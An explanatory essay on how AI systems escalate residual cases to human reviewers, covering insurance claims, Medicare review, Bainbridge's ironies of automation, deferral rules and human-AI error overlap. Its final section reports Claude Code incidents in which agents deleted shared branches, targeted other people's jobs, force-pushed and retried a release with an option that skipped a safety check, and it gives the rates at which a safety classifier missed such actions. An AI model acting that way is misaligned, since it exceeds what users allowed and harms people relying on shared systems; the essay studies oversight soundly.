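# Human review of the cases AI leaves undecided, and the problem of checking reasoning one took no part in

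## How work is divided between machines and human reviewers

In human review of automated decisions, a person, called the reviewer, approves, rejects or corrects what a computer system has decided or proposed. Organisations that handle many similar cases, such as insurance claims, rarely have someone look at each one. Software settles the routine cases and passes the rest, called residual cases, to a reviewer. Passing a case on is called escalation.

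Reviewers therefore see an unusual selection of cases. Some have no clear answer, and in others someone is trying to get a wrong one. Reviewers see each case only after a machine has read the documents and reached or proposed a result. They may have to take responsibility for a decision whose reasoning they took no part in.

### An insurer's claims line

In a simple case, a customer sends an insurer a claim with an invoice. A model reads the documents and produces a decision, such as "pay 180 euros", and a confidence score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the decision is to be right. Claims that score above a threshold the insurer chose beforehand go straight to payment, and a person decides those that score below it.

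Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the scores are accurate, meaning that decisions scored 0.95 are right 95 times in 100. The decision on a claim just above the threshold then has a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong, and nobody will check it. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cuts that chance to 1 in 100, but it also sends every claim scored between 0.95 and 0.99 to reviewers. The threshold therefore determines both the errors the insurer accepts unseen and the work left for people. This method depends on accurate scores, because a wrong decision with a high score never reaches a reviewer. Other deferral rules (rules for whether a system decides a case or escalates it) are based on more than confidence.

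*For People. For Pets. For Trust*, the German insurer Allianz's account of its own practice, describes how it divides claims between AI and human experts. Customers upload invoices, software extracts the text, and AI models check fields such as the invoice date and policy number against the policy data. If the system is uncertain, the case goes to a human expert. In German pet insurance, 49.7% of claims in 2025 went through with no human involvement, and simple ones were paid within hours.

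Allianz's Australian business divides the work differently, with a person deciding every payout regardless of the system's confidence. The company's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows a claim for 250 Australian dollars' worth of food that spoiled in a power cut. Seven AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, handle the claim. One plans the work and another protects data security. Others check the customer's coverage, whether a storm really struck, and whether there are signs of fraud, and a sixth calculates the payment. The seventh, an audit agent, reviews the process and summarises the other agents' decisions for a claims professional, who decides whether to pay. The professional therefore first sees the case in a summary written by the system under review. The process takes less than five minutes from filing to the final human review.

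Public insurers use the same structure with older technology. Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, runs every claim through checks called edits. The *Medicare Program Integrity Manual* (2024), published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, describes an edit as coded logic that pays a claim, denies it, or suspends it for review by a trained clinician or claims analyst. One type of edit compares the treatment with the diagnosis and flags, for example, a vitamin B12 injection for a patient with no condition that calls for one. Another counts how often a service occurs within a given period. These rules need no confidence score. CMS tells its contractors to focus reviews on the services that pose the greatest financial risk, which may have little to do with how hard a claim is to decide.

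Human reviewers examine very few Medicare claims. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the share at under 1% in a year when Medicare paid 1.2 billion claims (*Medicare Claim Review Programs Could Be Improved with Additional Prepayment Reviews*, 2016). The figure is old, but CMS's *Medicare Fee-for-Service Compliance Programs* still gives the share as "a very small percentage".

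### Before the action, after it, or at random

A person can check a decision before or after it takes effect. An organisation can also have people check a random sample of all its decisions.

In Medicare's prepayment review, a reviewer rules on a claim before it is paid. In postpayment review, the reviewer upholds or revises the original ruling after payment. GAO found few significant differences in the work the two require of contractors and care providers. But Medicare cannot recover every overpayment, so GAO wanted more review before payment.

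Incentives had pushed some contractors toward reviewing claims after payment. By law, one group of auditors earned its fees from the overpayments it recovered, and 85% of its reviews in 2013 and 2014 came after payment. Among the contractors that process the claims, 98% of reviews came before payment. Early review, however, makes honest claimants wait while their files are in the queue.

"Before" also covers two arrangements that can look much the same on a reviewer's screen. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call them a gate and a switch. A gate blocks the action until a person approves it, while a switch lets the system go ahead unless a person steps in. If the reviewer does nothing, a claim stays unpaid at a gate but is paid with a switch. The Australian food claims pass through a gate. Elapsed time does not matter to this distinction. If a system holds a day's decisions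 overnight and releases them only after someone has read the batch, the review still comes before the action.

Baum and Laux add a form of control in which people set limits in advance and revise them as they see how the system behaves, without looking at individual cases. One such limit would be a cap on the size of claim that software may handle. They treat periodic review after the fact as a way to correct the system's future behaviour, leaving past decisions unchanged. That fits many AI systems but fits Medicare only partly, because late review is more useful where an action can be undone, and in Medicare a postpayment reviewer can reverse the individual ruling and the agency can ask for its money back.

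In targeted review, early or late, reviewers look at claims that something has flagged, so they learn little about the rest. A random sample includes flagged and unflagged claims alike. CMS draws about 37,500 claims in each reporting period, at random within set groups, and an independent contractor checks them against the rules on coverage, coding and billing. Because the sample is random, its error rate is an estimate of the rate among all claims. For fiscal 2025, CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* puts improper payments at 6.55% of the total, or $28.83 billion. The rate was 3.15% for hospital inpatient claims and 24.12% for medical equipment and supplies.

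Auditors count a payment as improper if the provider fails to send the medical records, so the improper payment total includes some payments that may have been correct. CMS warns that the total is not a measure of fraud. Until 2002 a different office sampled only about 6,000 claims, enough for a national estimate but too few to compare contractors or types of service.

An audit of 37,500 claims is useful for showing where the errors are, since it directly corrects almost none of them in a programme of this size. CMS's *Medical Review and Education* lists the audit's findings among the sources contractors use to choose claims for review. Contractors also take small "probe" samples of 20 to 40 claims from a provider they already have doubts about, whereas the random audit can find errors that nobody suspected.

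### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Engineers encountered this division of labour decades earlier, in chemical plants and on flight decks. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She argued from other researchers' studies and from what operators did in control rooms, and ran no experiment of her own.

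Bainbridge starts with designers who regard human operators as unreliable and want to remove them. But designers also make mistakes, and these can be a major source of trouble in running the plant. They still leave operators the tasks "which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks were not put together as a sensible job for a person, and operators may get little support in doing them.

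Bainbridge describes two jobs left to the human operator of an automatic system. The operator must monitor the system and, when it goes wrong, either take over or call someone more experienced.

Research on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Plants therefore need alarms to detect problems, and somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Plants tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a log, but Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

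Even a fully attentive person monitoring the computer would face what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The plant installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so a person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is unclear what they could base that on if human judgement was too weak to make the decisions in the first place.

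Taking over requires skills that fade without practice and a mental picture of what the plant is doing at that moment. For experienced operators, this picture consists less of raw readings than of predictions and decisions already made, which they use to anticipate what is likely to happen next. It takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called in by an alarm at an automated plant has had no such preparation and must act on minimal information. Bainbridge applies the observation about manual plants to automated ones by inference, so it shows that the picture takes time to form but does not measure how long a takeover needs.

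How much this matters depends on how long the process can be left alone. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant can do it automatically. If the process can run on for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic. Bainbridge advised against building the plant if engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

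She warned that if operators are to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must use methods and criteria they can follow, at a pace they can keep up with, even when a less transparent method would be more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the computer "will be unable to trace back through the system's decision sequence". A reviewer in the same position cannot find the step where the disagreement begins, and can only accept or reject the whole result.

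### From control rooms to case files

Recent writers on AI have taken up the argument. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes office workers whose job shifts from producing content to evaluating and verifying what a model has produced. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the irony that the more capable an automated system is, the harder it is for a person to intervene reliably. Bainbridge made a separate claim, that the more advanced the system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. Human review is difficult because both claims are true at once.

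The clearest difference between a plant and an office is time. Operators cannot put a reactor on hold while they read up on it, but a claim can stay suspended while a reviewer prepares, and the invoice will not change in the meantime. The half hour of preparation therefore adds expense but not danger. This ought to favour human review, since Bainbridge herself concluded that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers".

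Offices can waste that advantage. Friedrichsen points out in *AI and the ironies of automation* that companies buy AI to work faster than people can. If a person must understand each output before it goes out, the whole process slows to human speed unless something helps the reviewer understand faster. Pressure to be productive then brings the urgency of a control room to work that had no natural deadline. For example, Allianz built its Australian claims system for the surges in claims that follow storms, when its staff are also busy with larger and more complicated losses.

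The other advantage is that a claims office keeps records, whereas the plant operator's picture of the process existed only in one person's head. The invoice and the policy stay on file, and so can a run record, the log of what an AI agent read, did and produced while working on the case. A reviewer who arrives late can go back over that log. Length makes reviewing harder, though. Friedrichsen describes AI agents that submit plans of 50 or 100 lines for approval, sometimes several hundred, which are nearly always sound but occasionally contain an error deep in confident prose.

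A summary gives the reviewer less to read but makes the review somewhat less independent. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form their own judgement alongside a machine from people whose judgement depends on what the machine shows them, and note that a person's value as an independent check often depends on this difference. A claims handler who opens the policy and looks up the weather is forming their own judgement, while one who reads only the audit agent's summary is much closer to depending on the machine.

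Bainbridge's remedy for the tracing problem is harder to apply to current AI. Engineers wrote the rules for the process computers of her day and could consult them. A neural network computes its decision from a vast number of learned values, with no list of rules to consult. Designers can still break a job into steps with separate results, as Allianz does with coverage, weather, fraud and payment. A reviewer who doubts that there was a storm can then dispute that finding alone.

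Failures can also be harder to detect in a claims office than in an industrial plant. Bainbridge worried that automatic controls could hide a developing fault by compensating for it, and she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". In a plant, even a hidden fault tends to show up eventually as a reading that will not come back into range. A claim paid in error may never be discovered, because no instrument registers the mistake and the customer who received the money has little reason to complain. Random audits are the closest equivalent a claims office has to the instruments that reveal faults in a plant.

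## Which cases machines leave for people

The oldest deferral rule weighs the harm of a mistake against the effort of a review. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) traces this line of work to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a program should decline to classify an item.

### Rules for escalating a case

Under Chow's rule, a system refers a case to a person when the referral costs less than the expected loss from letting the model decide. If a wrong decision costs 1, a referral costs a fraction c of that, and the model has a probability p of being right, the expected loss is 1 − p. The system therefore refers any case where the model's confidence is below 1 − c. For an insurer that loses 200 euros on a wrong decision and pays 10 euros for a review, c is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.95. If a review cost 40 euros, the threshold would drop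 to 0.80 and fewer claims would reach a person.

The rule requires accurate scores and applies the same penalty to every referral. It doesn't account for how likely the reviewer is to get a given case right.

A later approach, learning to defer, takes into account how accurate the person is as well as the model. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) describe a system with a classifier that proposes an answer and a "rejector" that chooses whether the classifier or the person gives the final one. Engineers train the two together to minimise errors in the final answers. If review time is not a constraint, the best policy is to escalate a case when the person is more likely to be right than the model. This can happen even when the model is fairly sure, because the person may know things that are not in the file. Training such a system is expensive because it requires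 past cases with both a person's answer and the correct one.

The two rules can disagree. If the model has a 60% chance of being right about a claim and the reviewer has a 55% chance, Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.95 sends the claim to the reviewer, while learning to defer leaves it with the model. If the model's chance is 96% and the reviewer's is 99%, Chow's rule leaves the claim with the model, and learning to defer sends it to the reviewer. Learning to defer therefore gives reviewers the cases they are more likely than the model to get right, which need not be the hardest ones.

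*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study, shows that escalating doubtful cases can lower accuracy if the reviewer is not accurate enough. The model alone was right 92.7% of the time. Escalating its doubtful cases to a simulated reviewer with 90% accuracy lowered overall accuracy to 91.3%, while a reviewer with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. The break-even point was about 93%, the model's own accuracy on the cases it escalated. An organisation therefore has to estimate its reviewers' accuracy from audited decisions before it can tell whether escalation helps.

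### An example with 10,000 claims

Suppose an insurer receives 9,000 easy claims and 1,000 hard ones. The machine is right on 99% of the easy claims, and staff are right on 97%. Staff are right on 75% of the hard claims. An easy claim takes them 2 minutes and a hard one takes 20. The insurer gives all the easy claims to the machine and leaves the hard ones to its staff.

| | People decide every claim | Machine decides the easy claims |
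|---|---|---|
| Errors on easy claims | 270 | 90 |
| Errors on hard claims | 250 | 250 |
| Total errors | 520 | 340 |
| Claims decided by people | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Human time | 633 hours | 333 hours |
| Average human time per claim | 3.8 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Reviewers' accuracy | 94.8% | 75% |

The change benefits the insurer and its customers, reducing errors by 180 and saving 300 hours. But the reviewers' caseload falls by 90%, while the time they need falls by only 47%. A manager who cut nine reviewers in ten to match the caseload would leave the rest with about 63 hours to do 333 hours of work.

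On average, the reviewers now take about five times as long per claim and make mistakes about five times as often, although nobody has become slower or less accurate at any kind of claim. Microsoft, which sells customer service bots, similarly argued in a post first published in 2021 that a rise in a call centre's average handling time can be a sign that the bots are working, because they have removed the short calls from the average.

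The example assumes that the system can tell easy claims from hard ones and that the claims that are hard for it are also hard for people. The general argument that the cases left over are harder for people depends on both assumptions, and on the system sending the hard cases to a person. Any of these can fail in practice.

### Bondi's wildlife pictures

Bondi and colleagues tested parts of this argument with photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Heat and wind often set off the cameras, so about seven pictures in ten contain no animal. A model scored each picture for the presence of an animal, and the system deferred any picture whose score fell within a middle band. The researchers chose a band that contained about 1% of the pictures.

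The system deferred 1,297 of roughly 150,000 test pictures. The model's accuracy was 0.978 on the pictures it kept and 0.577 on those it deferred, little better than a coin toss. In this task, low confidence did identify the cases the model was more likely to get wrong.

The researchers then recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 deferred pictures, half of which the model had classified correctly. With no information about the model, people were right 58.4% of the time. When they were told only that the model had deferred, their accuracy rose to 61.9%, perhaps because they expected a difficult picture and concentrated harder. Their accuracy was about 56.5% when they saw only the model's prediction and about 59% when they were told both the prediction and that the model had deferred.

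The prediction did harm because people followed it more when it was wrong. Seeing only the prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on pictures the model had misclassified and raised it by 5.1 points on pictures it had classified correctly.

Volunteers who had labelled the full collection earlier were individually right about 96% of the time, so the drop to 58.4% resembles the one in the claims example. The selection of pictures cannot explain the whole drop, because the participants were newcomers with brief training. Better evidence comes from a comparison within the experiment. When people could not see the prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the pictures the model had got right and on 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is about what guessing would achieve.

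Bondi and colleagues did not expect the effects of the messages to carry over to every dataset or to more expert reviewers. In a later experiment with clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), holding back unreliable predictions reduced the harm from misplaced trust in the machine, but clinicians missed more true cases.

### Confidence as a sign of difficulty

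Language models answer far more varied questions than the wildlife model, which had one narrow task with two possible answers, and their confidence is a weaker guide to whether they are right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual claims, deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. It also measured how well two models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were drawn at random, the confidence of Anthropic's Sonnet was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, and that of Google's Gemini about 68%, compared with 50% by chance.

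Such a signal can still be useful for part of the caseload. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) ranked a model's answers to 100 problems by a confidence estimate based partly on how far repeated attempts agreed. Overall, 62 answers were right, including 47 of the 50 ranked most confident. An organisation could accept that half and review the rest, but it would miss three errors. The ranking did not help within the less confident half, where 6 of the 25 higher-ranked answers were right, compared with 9 of the 25 lower-ranked ones.

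High confidence scores can also be badly inflated. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined thousands of answers to which two small language models had assigned an average probability of at least 0.95. Only about three-quarters were right. An insurer that trusted such scores would expect at most 1 in 20 of its unreviewed decisions to be wrong, when about 1 in 4 would be. Rejecting the least certain fifth of the answers in the study raised accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points for one model and 5.5 for the other.

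Models that do the same work differ in how reliably their confidence shows which cases need review. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), confidence was useful for choosing which posts to review with a model called Jev, and much less reliable with one called Laya. Confidence can also become less reliable when the cases change, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes from earlier work on question answering. An insurer that tested its confidence threshold on pet claims would need to test it again before using it on storm damage claims.

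### Cases that are hard for both

Even a perfect measure of how hard a case is for the machine would not directly measure how hard it is for the reviewer. Shi and colleagues compared the two by having three people answer each item and taking their most common answer. These committees were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. The committees were right on about 76% of the items Sonnet got right and 36.7% of those it got wrong. The correlation between human and machine errors was 0.41, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both fail on exactly the same items. The correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors was 0.60, so a second model was more likely than a person to repeat the first one's mistakes.

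Other fields show a similar overlap. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites evidence from breast screening that lesions radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that people and models tended to err in the same direction in forecasting experiments. The researchers prompted the models to correct for human errors, argue against the human view or rely on different information. The correlation between human and model errors turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

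Content moderation often lacks a correct answer to measure errors against, so Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, measured effort. 1,854 people and six AI models saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose the one more likely to break a hate speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer to choose, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more reasoning text. Across types of offensive language, the correlation between human time and machine effort was 0.85 to 0.93, but for single decisions it was only 0.15 to 0.19. The length of a model's reasoning is therefore much better at identifying difficult kinds of post than at predicting which post a reviewer will find difficult, and a moderation system has to route single posts.

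On some tasks, the cases that models get wrong overlap little with those that people find hard. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared two fine-tuned models, working together, with the majority view of 48 senior experts on 89 management research pitches. The experts were right on 24 of the 56 pitches the models judged correctly (43%) and on 13 of the 33 the models got wrong (39%), so the models' failure on a pitch barely predicted how the experts would do. On word puzzles, *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found correlations of only 0.28 to 0.42 between what people found difficult and what models missed. Larger models do not necessarily come closer to people. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), their estimates of which exam questions were hard converged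 with one another but differed from the students' actual experience.

How hard an undecided case is for a person probably depends on why the machine found it hard. A blurred picture of a distant animal may show too little for either to identify it, but a claim written in a language the model handles poorly may be simple for a reviewer who speaks it. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) found that a single threshold led a system to defer more often in some languages than in others, including on requests where its leading answer was correct. Those requests are easy for reviewers, but the people who made them may wait longer for an answer.

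### Confident errors

In the claims example, the machine's 90 mistakes on easy claims never reach a reviewer, and they make up more than a quarter of the remaining errors. Sending all the easy claims back to people would raise the number of mistakes on them from 90 to 270. The insurer has to find the 90, and a confidence threshold finds them only if they have lower scores than the machine's correct decisions on easy claims.

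AI systems often fail to flag the cases they get wrong. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a widely used language model that runs on people's own devices, found that the model's confidence was so uniformly high that it could not be used to tell errors from correct answers. Asking the same question repeatedly and checking whether the answers agreed helped, but each extra attempt uses more computing. Repetition is also unlikely to expose a mistake that the model makes in the same way each time.

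Shi and colleagues measured how much a system could gain by routing each case to the better source, AI or human. Someone who always knew whether to take Sonnet's answer or the human committee's would have been right on 78.0% of items, nearly 13 points more than Sonnet alone. The researchers tried to achieve that gain with 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and other settings. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below using whichever source was better overall. They had deliberately picked tasks on which models often fail, so the accuracy figures are lower than a claims office should expect.

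Hard cases can also miss review because nobody is free to take them. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) treats customer service chatbots and fraud screening as queues for a limited staff, so how many cases should be escalated depends partly on how busy the staff are. Under this rule, a doubtful insurance claim might go to a person in a quiet week but be paid without review after a storm. Some systems don't select cases by difficulty at all. Medicare, for example, focuses on the services that put the most money at risk. The argument's least secure assumption is that hard cases reach people.

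### Reviewers whose accuracy changes

Learning to defer compares the model with a person, and most versions, including that of Mozannar and colleagues, treat the person's accuracy as fixed. Bondi's results conflict with that assumption, since a one-line message changed how well people did. In 2026 researchers began to build systems for reviewers who get better or worse during a working day.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that counts the cases it has sent to a person. The researchers assume that the person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines as the count grows. For each new case, the system considers how accurate the reviewer is likely to be at that point, so late in a session it may keep a hard case that it would have sent to the reviewer earlier. At every level of automation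 tested, it outperformed methods that assume constant accuracy. However, the reviewers were simulated and tired according to the researchers' own formula, so the result shows what such a system can gain if real people tire in a similar way.

The system in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) learns from the reviewer's record of right and wrong answers, without assuming how the reviewer's accuracy declines. The paper cites a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. In image tests with simulated reviewers based on three real annotators, the system improved accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 points. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, the last too small to distinguish from chance.

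With this method, the system can measure a reviewer's accuracy only on cases it escalates. If it stops sending cases to someone who is tired, it cannot detect when they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally escalating a case to check. They also warn that shifting work from tired people to the model reduces human oversight, which is dangerous if the model is wrong.

Both methods leave out how tiring each case is. Zhang and colleagues add one to the workload for every case, whether it takes 2 minutes or 20, and in the simulations by Mou and colleagues accuracy depends only on a case's place in the sequence. This omission may be serious where a machine has removed the easy work. ICMI, which writes for the call-centre trade, argues that short routine calls used to give staff a mental rest between difficult ones, though it does not measure this effect. If ICMI is right, automation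 makes reviewers tire faster as well as giving them harder cases.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses who should decide a case and also what extra information that person should receive.

### Measured changes in people's work

The best field evidence comes from customer service. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 workers and 680,676 chats at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, in August 2024. The company randomly assigned some workers to supervise an AI agent that answered standard enquiries, while still handling non-standard enquiries themselves. The other workers handled every chat themselves.

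The agent finished 35% of its 11,069 chats without help, and those chats were 64.6% shorter than similar ones handled entirely by people. Chats that a monitoring program escalated because the problem was beyond the agent ran 19.1% longer than similar human-only chats. Those it escalated because the customer was frustrated ran 40.8% longer, and those that supervisors took over on their own initiative ran 9.5% longer.

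These figures include the customer's time with the agent, so they overstate any increase in the worker's own time. The researchers matched each chat to a human-only one on twelve characteristics, but problems the agent cannot solve may be harder in ways those characteristics do not record. The agent also made some cases harder for the worker who took over. Customers in the frustrated group had often been through a long, fruitless exchange with it first. They were 6 percentage points more likely to contact the company again about the same problem, and their ratings were almost a point lower on a five-point scale.

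The non-standard chats, which people handled from start to finish, became 1.8% shorter and received slightly higher ratings. Workers who had less of the routine work to do switched away from these chats less often. But standard enquiries made up only 5.8% of all chats, so the experiment cannot show what happens when automation removes most of the easy work, as in the claims example.

Reports from the call-centre industry suggest larger changes, on weaker evidence. CX Foundation (2026) describes a study by Zendesk, a seller of customer service software, in which the median workload of human agents rose by 87% while average headcount grew by 3.5%. Zendesk attributes this to AI absorbing demand that companies could not have afforded to serve with people alone. On that account, the change is as much in the volume of work as in its difficulty. According to UC Today's *AI in Contact Centers*, 61%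 of call-centre leaders told the software company Calabrio that conversations had become more challenging since they adopted AI. That survey recorded managers' impressions and did not compare handling times before and after adoption.

For insurance claims, even evidence of this kind is scarce. TechSpot's *Claims adjusters say AI is making the insurance process harder, not easier* (2026) reports that 98% of the claims adjusters' reviews on the jobs site Glassdoor that mentioned AI were negative. But people choose whether to post such reviews, and US employment in the occupation had just fallen by 21% in a year, so the figure is weak evidence about the cases adjusters handle. One former employee of a large insurer said more specifically that the company's AI often put claims in the wrong category, and that adjusters had to move the files to the right department and deal with faulty summaries.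 Such work takes up reviewers' time, but it isn't difficult in the sense relevant to the argument.

In content moderation, outsiders can rarely see which decisions a person made. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) treats a long delay between a post on the social network Bluesky and its moderation label as a sign of human involvement. Because the study identifies human decisions by their slowness, it cannot test whether people are left with the slower cases.

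## Ambiguous cases and adversarial cases

An ambiguous case has no settled right answer because facts are missing, the rule is vague or the organisation's aims conflict. An adversarial case is one that someone has shaped to make the system or the reviewer decide it wrongly.

Reviewers have to handle ambiguous and adversarial cases differently. Suppose a customer claims for a stolen bicycle without sending a receipt. If the customer is honest, the reviewer can ask for the receipt and settle the claim when it arrives. If the customer never owned a bicycle, the same request may bring in a forged receipt, which makes the claim look stronger. The reviewer would do better to ask the shop, because the customer does not control its records. But doing that for every lost receipt would delay honest customers and use up reviewers' time, so the reviewer has to judge which kind of case it is before knowing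 whether the claim is true.

### Missing facts, vague rules and conflicting aims

A reviewer can find out why a case is ambiguous by asking whether another fact, a clearer rule or a choice of priorities would settle it. The table applies this test to an imaginary claim for food that spoiled in a power cut.

| Source of ambiguity | What would settle it | Example | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
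| Missing fact | Another fact | The customer does not say how long the power was off | The customer or the electricity company |
| Vague rule | A clearer rule | The policy requires "reasonable care", and the customer opened the freezer several times | Whoever writes or interprets the policy |
| Conflicting aims | A choice of priorities | The insurer wants to pay storm victims within a day and also to check every receipt | A manager with authority over both aims |

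More documents from the customer will not clarify "reasonable care". A reviewer who settles the meaning alone is making policy for a single claim, and a colleague may decide the next claim the other way. A reviewer also can't resolve a conflict between speed and checking by reading the file more closely.

Real cases often mix these problems. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a worker in Colorado who quit after the employer cut the hourly wage from $35 to $25, when the local rate was $32 to $38. To receive unemployment benefits, the worker must have objected to the cut, and the cut must have been "unreasonable". The description does not mention an objection, so a fact may be missing. "Unreasonable" is vague, but the state's guide turns part of it into questions of fact for officials to consider, including whether the cut applied to one person or to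 everyone in the same class of job, and the state of the employer's finances. Someone still has to weigh the answers, and that takes experience. A claims processor in California said he kept taking questions to senior colleagues because he had only been there for 17 years.

### Models that decide too early

Afane and colleagues tested whether AI systems notice that a fact is missing. Colorado's labour department gave them access to the materials it uses to train the officials who decide benefit claims. The researchers wrote 250 questions about eligibility and related points of law. In 56% of the questions, they left out one to four facts needed for a decision, so the correct answer was "inconclusive". They gave four AI systems the same laws and official guidance, and tested all four with a standard prompt. They then tested three of the systems with detailed instructions to withhold a decision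 when critical information was missing.

| System | Complete cases, standard prompt | Incomplete cases, standard prompt | Complete cases, detailed instructions | Incomplete cases, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | not tested | not tested |

With the standard prompt, the systems got 15% of the incomplete cases right on average. Cases missing a single fact were especially difficult because they look most like complete ones. Sonnet and NotebookLM got only 7% of these right. GPT 5.2 recognised 70% of the cases missing four facts. Sonnet denied benefits in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, although none contained a fact that disqualified the claimant.

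The standard prompt asked for a "clear determination" and did not mention that the system could decline to give one. The 15% therefore measures how these systems responded to an ordinary request for a decision. They did better with detailed instructions, but those instructions made GPT 5.2 too cautious, and its accuracy on complete cases fell by 17 percentage points. In a benefits office, reviewers would then receive many cases that the system could have settled.

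Afane and colleagues reduced this trade-off by dividing the work into steps. In their system, SPEC, one AI agent lists the legal requirements. Another compares each requirement with the facts of the case and marks it as satisfied or unaddressed. A third checks both results and decides whether any remaining gap could change the outcome. If one could, the system answers "inconclusive" and lists the missing information. SPEC was right on 89% of complete cases and 89% of incomplete ones. When the researchers merged the final check with the comparison of facts, accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 70%.

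The list of gaps also helps the person who takes over. A reviewer who reads that the employer never supplied its written policy can ask for it, while one who receives only a low confidence score has to find out what is wrong with the file.

Confidence scores are a poor substitute for such a list, because a score can be high and accurate even when an important fact is missing. Suppose 97 in 100 people with similar files turn out to be ineligible. A score of 0.97 for a denial would then be accurate, and the denial would pass a threshold of 0.95. But officials have a duty to establish the facts about each claimant, and the three eligible claimants would lose their benefits because nobody asked about the missing fact.

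The study covers only the simplest kind of ambiguity. The researchers created gaps by removing facts from complete cases, whereas in real files the parties contradict each other and dispute which facts matter. The study did not test whether SPEC helps when a rule is itself vague or when aims conflict. The four systems date from around the start of 2026, and newer ones may recognise gaps more often.

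### Unclear permission

AI agents that act on a user's instructions create another kind of ambiguous case, where it is unclear what the user allowed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives examples from the company's log of incidents with Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. In auto mode, a second AI model called a classifier approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user.

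One user told the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A clearer instruction would have settled which branches the agent could delete.

Another user said "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a group of shared computers. The agent looked up the running jobs and tried to delete the one with the closest name, which could have belonged to someone else. The agent lacked information about which job the user meant, and it could have obtained this by asking.

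A third incident comes closer to a conflict of aims. A command to release software failed a safety check, and the agent retried it with an option that skipped the check. The user wanted the release to go ahead, but the check protected systems that other people relied on. Only someone with authority over those systems could decide whether the release mattered more than that protection.

When permission is vague, Anthropic's classifier treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It also treats "can we fix this?" as a question, so the agent isn't allowed to take it as an order to make changes.

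Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and it missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the code's existing history. The request was related to the force-push but did not authorise it. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

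Some of the classifier's misses result from reducing interruptions. It first runs a quick filter, which missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions and flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Over 10,000 ordinary actions, the second check would reduce false alarms from about 850 to about 40.

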